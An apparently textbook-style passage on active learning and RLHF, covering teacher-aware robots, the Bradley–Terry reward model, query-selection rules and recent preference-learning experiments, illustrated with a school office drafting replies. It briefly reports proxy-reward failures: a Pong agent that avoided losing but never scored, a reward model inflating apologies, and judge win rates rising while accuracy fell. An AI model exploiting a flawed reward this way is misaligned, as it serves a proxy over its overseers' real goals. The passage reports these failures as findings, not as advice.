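The teacher-aware robot fails with literal people because half of those who want the tall shape start at the side. This pairing is the worst of the four combinations, as Milli and Dragan's proof implies. The teacher-aware robot makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than half of people signal their goal.

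However, the mistakes differ in whether a person can prevent them. Someone who gets a wide shape by accident can learn to start on top next time, but no action gets a wide shape from the literal robot in that round. This supports Lazarski and Fisac's view that teacher-aware robots give people more control even if the model of the person is inaccurate. But this argument assumes that people discover the convention, and no people took part in the study. Their solution also requires every goal to have an action that signals it clearly without reducing the human's reward. The paperclip example doesn't meet this condition, since signalling there slightly reduces it.

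### Making the learner easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest instead building simpler robots that people can teach more easily. Colella and colleagues' results support this. Their program displayed its current estimate of the curve and its uncertainty after every answer, and in a small pilot without this display, people were much less able to steer the program. Peltola and colleagues also conclude that users need to be able to predict how a system will react.

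For the mailbox, this could mean showing the secretary which messages the program is likely to ask about next, and adding a button for requesting a different kind. A secretary who noticed that no polite complaints were coming up could then ask for some directly. They would not have to label an absence note as a complaint to prompt them, and the program would not have to infer whether that label was meant as a fact or a hint.

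## What changes when the questions are about people's preferences?

Suppose the school office also wants the program to draft replies to complaints. Several replies to a complaint might be acceptable, so no stored label can show which is best. The secretary may find it hard to say what makes a good reply, or to score one out of ten, but can usually pick the better of two drafts.

A program can learn from such choices in two stages. First it fits a reward model, which gives each draft a reward, a number estimating how much the secretary would like it. Then it trains the part that writes the drafts to produce ones with higher rewards. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots.

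### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that a person prefers draft A to draft B:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the formula predicts that the secretary will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and equal rewards give 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

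Training adjusts the rewards to make the secretary's choices as probable as possible. Each choice pushes the chosen draft's reward up and the other's down, more strongly when the choice was unexpected. In the first example, choosing A gives a push of 0.27, while choosing B gives a push of 0.73 in the opposite direction.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used this method to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. People watched a pair of one- or two-second clips and said which was better, that they were equally good, or that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, which had no ready-made reward, from about 900 answers.

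Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because people were more consistent when comparing than when scoring. They also allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability that someone prefers one option never exceeds 95%, however large the gap between the two options.

### No answer key, and a pool that moves

When the secretary sorts messages, the office can check the program against the right folders. When the questions are about preferences, the secretary's choices are the only standard, and they may not be stable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question suggests. The study found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so averaging would not cancel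 them out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of what was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This problem may be more common with query rules that look for close calls, because someone with no real preference between two drafts still has to pick one.

The pool also changes during training. The school's messages stay the same whatever the program learns, but the drafts come from the system that the secretary's answers are training. Suppose the secretary prefers drafts with one apology to drafts with none. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for every added apology, and the program may start writing drafts with five. No earlier question covered such drafts, so the secretary has to judge some of them too.

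Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they asked all their questions at the start of training. On the game Pong, the reward model sometimes learned only part of the goal, so the player avoided losing points but never tried to score, and its rallies repeated endlessly.

### Why the most uncertain comparison can be useless

Suppose the program thinks the secretary is equally likely to prefer warm replies or brief ones. It could show two drafts that differ by a single friendly word, which makes a draft worth 0.02 more to someone who likes warmth and 0.02 less to someone who likes brevity. Or it could show a warm draft and a brief one, where the preferred draft is worth 2 more than the other.

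| | Near-identical drafts | Warm draft and brief draft |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the warmer draft, if the secretary prefers warmth | 50.5% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing it, if the secretary prefers brevity | 49.5% | 12% |
| Program's prediction | 50% | 50% |
| Probability that the secretary prefers warmth, after choosing the warmer draft | 50.5% | 88% |
| Expected information | Less than 0.0001 bits | 0.47 bits |

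Uncertainty sampling rates the two questions equally because the program's prediction is 50% for both. But the answer to the first question would teach the program almost nothing, and the secretary would have to search for the difference between the drafts.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found the same flaw in volume removal in *Asking Easy Questions*. Under this popular rule, a robot chooses each question to eliminate as many possible preferences as it can. Suppose the robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be right. It asks a person to compare 4.9 with 5.1, which divides the range in half, but the two speeds are too close for the person to tell apart.

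For two options, the rule's score is 1 minus the sum of their squared predicted probabilities. Both questions in the table score 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, the maximum. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with two identical options also reaches this maximum. They point out that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question usually stopped at a different one.

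Their remedy is to maximise information gain, as BALD does, by subtracting the person's uncertainty about the answer from the program's. Identical options score 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question that divides the possible preferences in half, and that everyone can answer with certainty, scores 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

### Do people find these questions easier?

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules with 15 people in two simulations, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people and a real robot. Participants answered 30 questions in random order, half from each rule. They rated the information-gain questions as significantly easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart among the information-gain questions, and preferred the behaviour the system learned from those questions.

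This is good evidence against volume removal, but participants never compared the information-gain questions with random ones. When the answers were simulated, information-gain questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. Information gain also depends on a good model of what people can distinguish. If the formula assumes that the secretary notices every comma, the program may still ask about commas.

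An "about equal" button helps in such cases. In the simulations, it reduced wrong answers under both rules, and it meant that a question with identical options was no longer ideal under volume removal.

Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The program subtracts a cost from each question's information gain and stops when the result is negative for every question. If the best remaining comparison would provide 0.05 bits and the office sets the cost of the secretary's time at 0.1 bits per question, the program should stop. The cost is hard to set because people don't normally value working time in bits.

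### The first mixed results

Christiano and colleagues chose most of their questions by how much their reward models disagreed. They trained three models on different random samples of people's answers, generated ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. This should avoid pairs of near-identical clips, because all three models would predict about a 50% chance that people prefer either clip. In some tasks, however, this method worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

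They called the rule "a crude approximation" and suggested estimating the value of each answer instead. Their comparison used simulated answers that perfectly reflected the true reward, so human error can't explain the failures. Asking fewer questions would also have saved little money. For an Atari game, they estimated $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so halving the number of questions would have saved $18.

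*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that followed up these mixed results, found that whether active selection beats random selection depends heavily on the environment and the task. The 2025 experiments by Erskine and colleagues, which asked about single actions instead of pairs, suggest one reason. In a taxi game with many good routes, choosing the most uncertain actions worked almost exactly as well as choosing at random. Choosing the most uncertain actions helped more in mazes where every successful route had to pass through a few narrow gates. Erskine and colleagues think that where many actions are acceptable, high uncertainty may just mean that several are about equally good.

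Their clearest gains came in controlling blood glucose in simulated patients. The table gives the share of time during training that glucose stayed in the healthy range.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing the questions added five to eight points.

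The four simulated trainers in these experiments were right 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time, and the program estimated their reliability as it learned. Even the worst trainer was useful, because once the program has estimated that a trainer is usually wrong, it can treat that trainer's approval as evidence of a mistake.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a common method for comparisons that gives each annotator a rationality parameter β, which in the simplest version multiplies the gap between two rewards. With a gap of 1, someone with β = 2 chooses the better draft 88% of the time, and someone with β = 0.2 only 55%. The program can then choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. But if most of the staff prefer warm replies, a colleague who consistently prefers brief ones will seem unreliable, even though they just have different taste.

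### Choosing comparisons for language models

Early work on active selection for language models reported clear benefits. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) combined the language model's uncertainty about what to write with its certainty about which answer was better, and reported faster learning and better final results. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024), a method called BAL-PM needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on datasets of human preferences.

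Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, looked for comparisons that are neither too close nor too obvious. If two drafts differ in a single feature by an amount x, the information that a choice gives about that feature's weight is

x² · p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first draft. With a weight of 1, a difference of 0.02 gives 0.0001, a difference of 2 gives 0.42, and a difference of 6 gives only 0.09, because the answer is nearly certain. Shen and colleagues compare the last case to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. With many features, their rule selects a batch of pairs that also differ from one another in varied ways.

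One study compared eight query rules on two datasets and three language models. The rule it proposed and a version that also took account of earlier answers were the most accurate and stable. Learning was faster still when the rules could pair responses to different prompts. However, existing reward models, not people, judged all the pairs. A reward model can easily compare an apology for a cold lunch with a reply about a lost coat, but a person might reasonably ask what "better" means.

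### Large gaps instead of uncertain answers

The best question for learning someone's preferences may not produce the best training data. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each prompt, chose two of the answers, and asked another model to judge them. They used the judgements to train reward models and to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from choices without a separate reward model. The table gives improvements over the starting models on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

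| How they chose each pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Large model's answer preferred to a small model's, with no judge (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For fine-tuning, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large gaps gave better results than 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in data was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the results of training on a full dataset collected without active selection.

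The last row complicates the claim about saving labels. DeltaQwen produced the best fine-tuned model with no questions, by assuming that the large model's answer was better. It did much worse for reward models and with two other fine-tuning methods, but its success with DPO suggests that much of the benefit of large gaps came from contrasting good text with bad text, and little from anyone's judgement.

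In the school office, then, a polite draft and a rude one could help the program learn to write better replies, even though it can already predict which one the secretary would choose. The secretary's choice would reveal almost nothing about whether they prefer warmth or brevity. Melikidze and colleagues' judge scored truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and whether answers followed instructions, so their experiment measured general quality rather than one person's taste.

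### A strong random baseline

In other recent tests, active selection brought little or no benefit. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested a method that picks the prompts on which the language model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. With four language models of up to 7 billion parameters, the method had no consistent advantage over random selection and took about 20 times as long per cycle. The extra time might be acceptable when people answer slowly and the method chooses better questions, but here it generally didn't.

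Melikidze and colleagues could pair answers from 30 models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues used only answers from the model they were training. Answers from a single model probably differ less from each other, which leaves a query rule little to choose from. Oh and colleagues also think that the model's own answers are already so relevant to it that random pairs teach it enough.

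Their results also show how hard it is to measure success without an answer key. They counted how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. With a weak judge, this win rate could exceed 90% while accuracy on standard tests fell by more than ten percentage points. Active selection protected one small model, Gemma-2B, from such drops. When the task was to avoid harmful answers, random selection lowered its test accuracy by an average of about 10 points with one judge and about 12 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged.

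Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. Their algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a standard method that used 200,000. They extrapolate that the reduction would reach a factor of 1,000 with a million labels. The algorithm also updates the language model and the reward model continually and changes the training rule, so the tenfold figure doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing better questions.

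In this experiment, a reward model trained on real human feedback simulated the people. It drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, which the learner also assumed, so the learner had the right form of model for how the simulated people choose. Real annotators may get tired, change their minds or have no preference. All of these tests from 2025 and 2026 put the chosen questions to models rather than people, so the reported savings are in models' answers, and an office can't assume it would save the same share of a secretary's time.

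### Questions that show what the program has learned

A question also affects what the person thinks the program knows. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned to stack them but is unsure how high to carry them. It could ask its owner to choose between two movements in three ways:

- An informative question shows one movement that stays low and stacks the dishes, and another that stays high and doesn't stack them. The answer reveals the preferred height, but the owner may think the robot still hasn't learned to stack.
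- A revealing question shows two similar movements that both stack the dishes, at slightly different heights. The owner can see what the robot has learned, but the answer says little about the preferred height.
- A combined question shows one movement that stays low and another that starts high and comes down to stack the dishes. The heights clearly differ, and both movements show that the robot can stack.

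To find combined questions, the robot needs a summary of what it has learned that a person could infer. Habibian and colleagues use the average and spread of each feature across the movements the robot would now choose. The dish robot might have an average stacking error of 0 with no spread, and an average height of 0.5 with a spread of 0.3. A good question keeps the stacking error fixed and varies the height. The robot scores each possible question by how much it expects to learn from the answer and how accurately the person would infer the summary from the question.

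Habibian and colleagues used simulations, an online survey and in-person studies to test questions chosen both to inform the robot and to show people what it had learned. When questions were chosen only to inform the robot, people understood its learning no better than with random questions, and the robot learned no more from questions chosen only to reveal its learning than from random ones. When questions were chosen for both purposes, the robot learned as quickly as with existing methods, and people could also see what it had learned.

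This could help with the problem of the robot Simon, whose questions led people to underestimate how much it had learned. In the school office, if the program has learned that every reply should include an apology but is unsure about length, it could show a long draft and a short one that both apologise. An easier option for a program that works with text is to display "Learned: include an apology. Unsure: length" above the drafts, so the secretary doesn't have to infer this from them.

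### Asking in words

Language models can also ask clarifying questions, such as "Should this reply offer a refund?" One answer may reveal a preference that would take many comparisons to infer. In Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' simulated household, an assistant that weighed the value of each question needed to ask far fewer.

Asking can also be a slow way to learn what someone could simply explain. Kendapadi, Zaman and colleagues (2024), in *INTERACT*, had "student" language models question "teacher" models about news articles, film plots and other material that the students had not seen. The students took a quiz after each exchange. On the text material, GPT-4o mini's average score was:

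| What the student received | Quiz score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% |
| Answers to five rounds of questions | 73.7% |
| A written lesson | 78.8% |
| The lesson, then answers to five rounds of questions | 81.2% |

The six other models showed the same pattern. Five rounds of questions helped a lot when the student knew nothing, but less than the lesson did, and they added only about two or three points after the lesson. The quizzes tested facts, and preferences may be harder to put in a lesson. Even so, an office should probably let the secretary write a short paragraph about what makes a good reply before the program starts asking questions.

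Both experiments used models in place of users, so they couldn't measure how much the questions burden people. A simulated user doesn't become impatient as the questions continue, but some of the people who taught Simon disliked its constant questions. An office could measure the burden by comparing how long the secretary takes to get a satisfactory reply with and without clarifying questions, including the time spent answering them and editing the draft.
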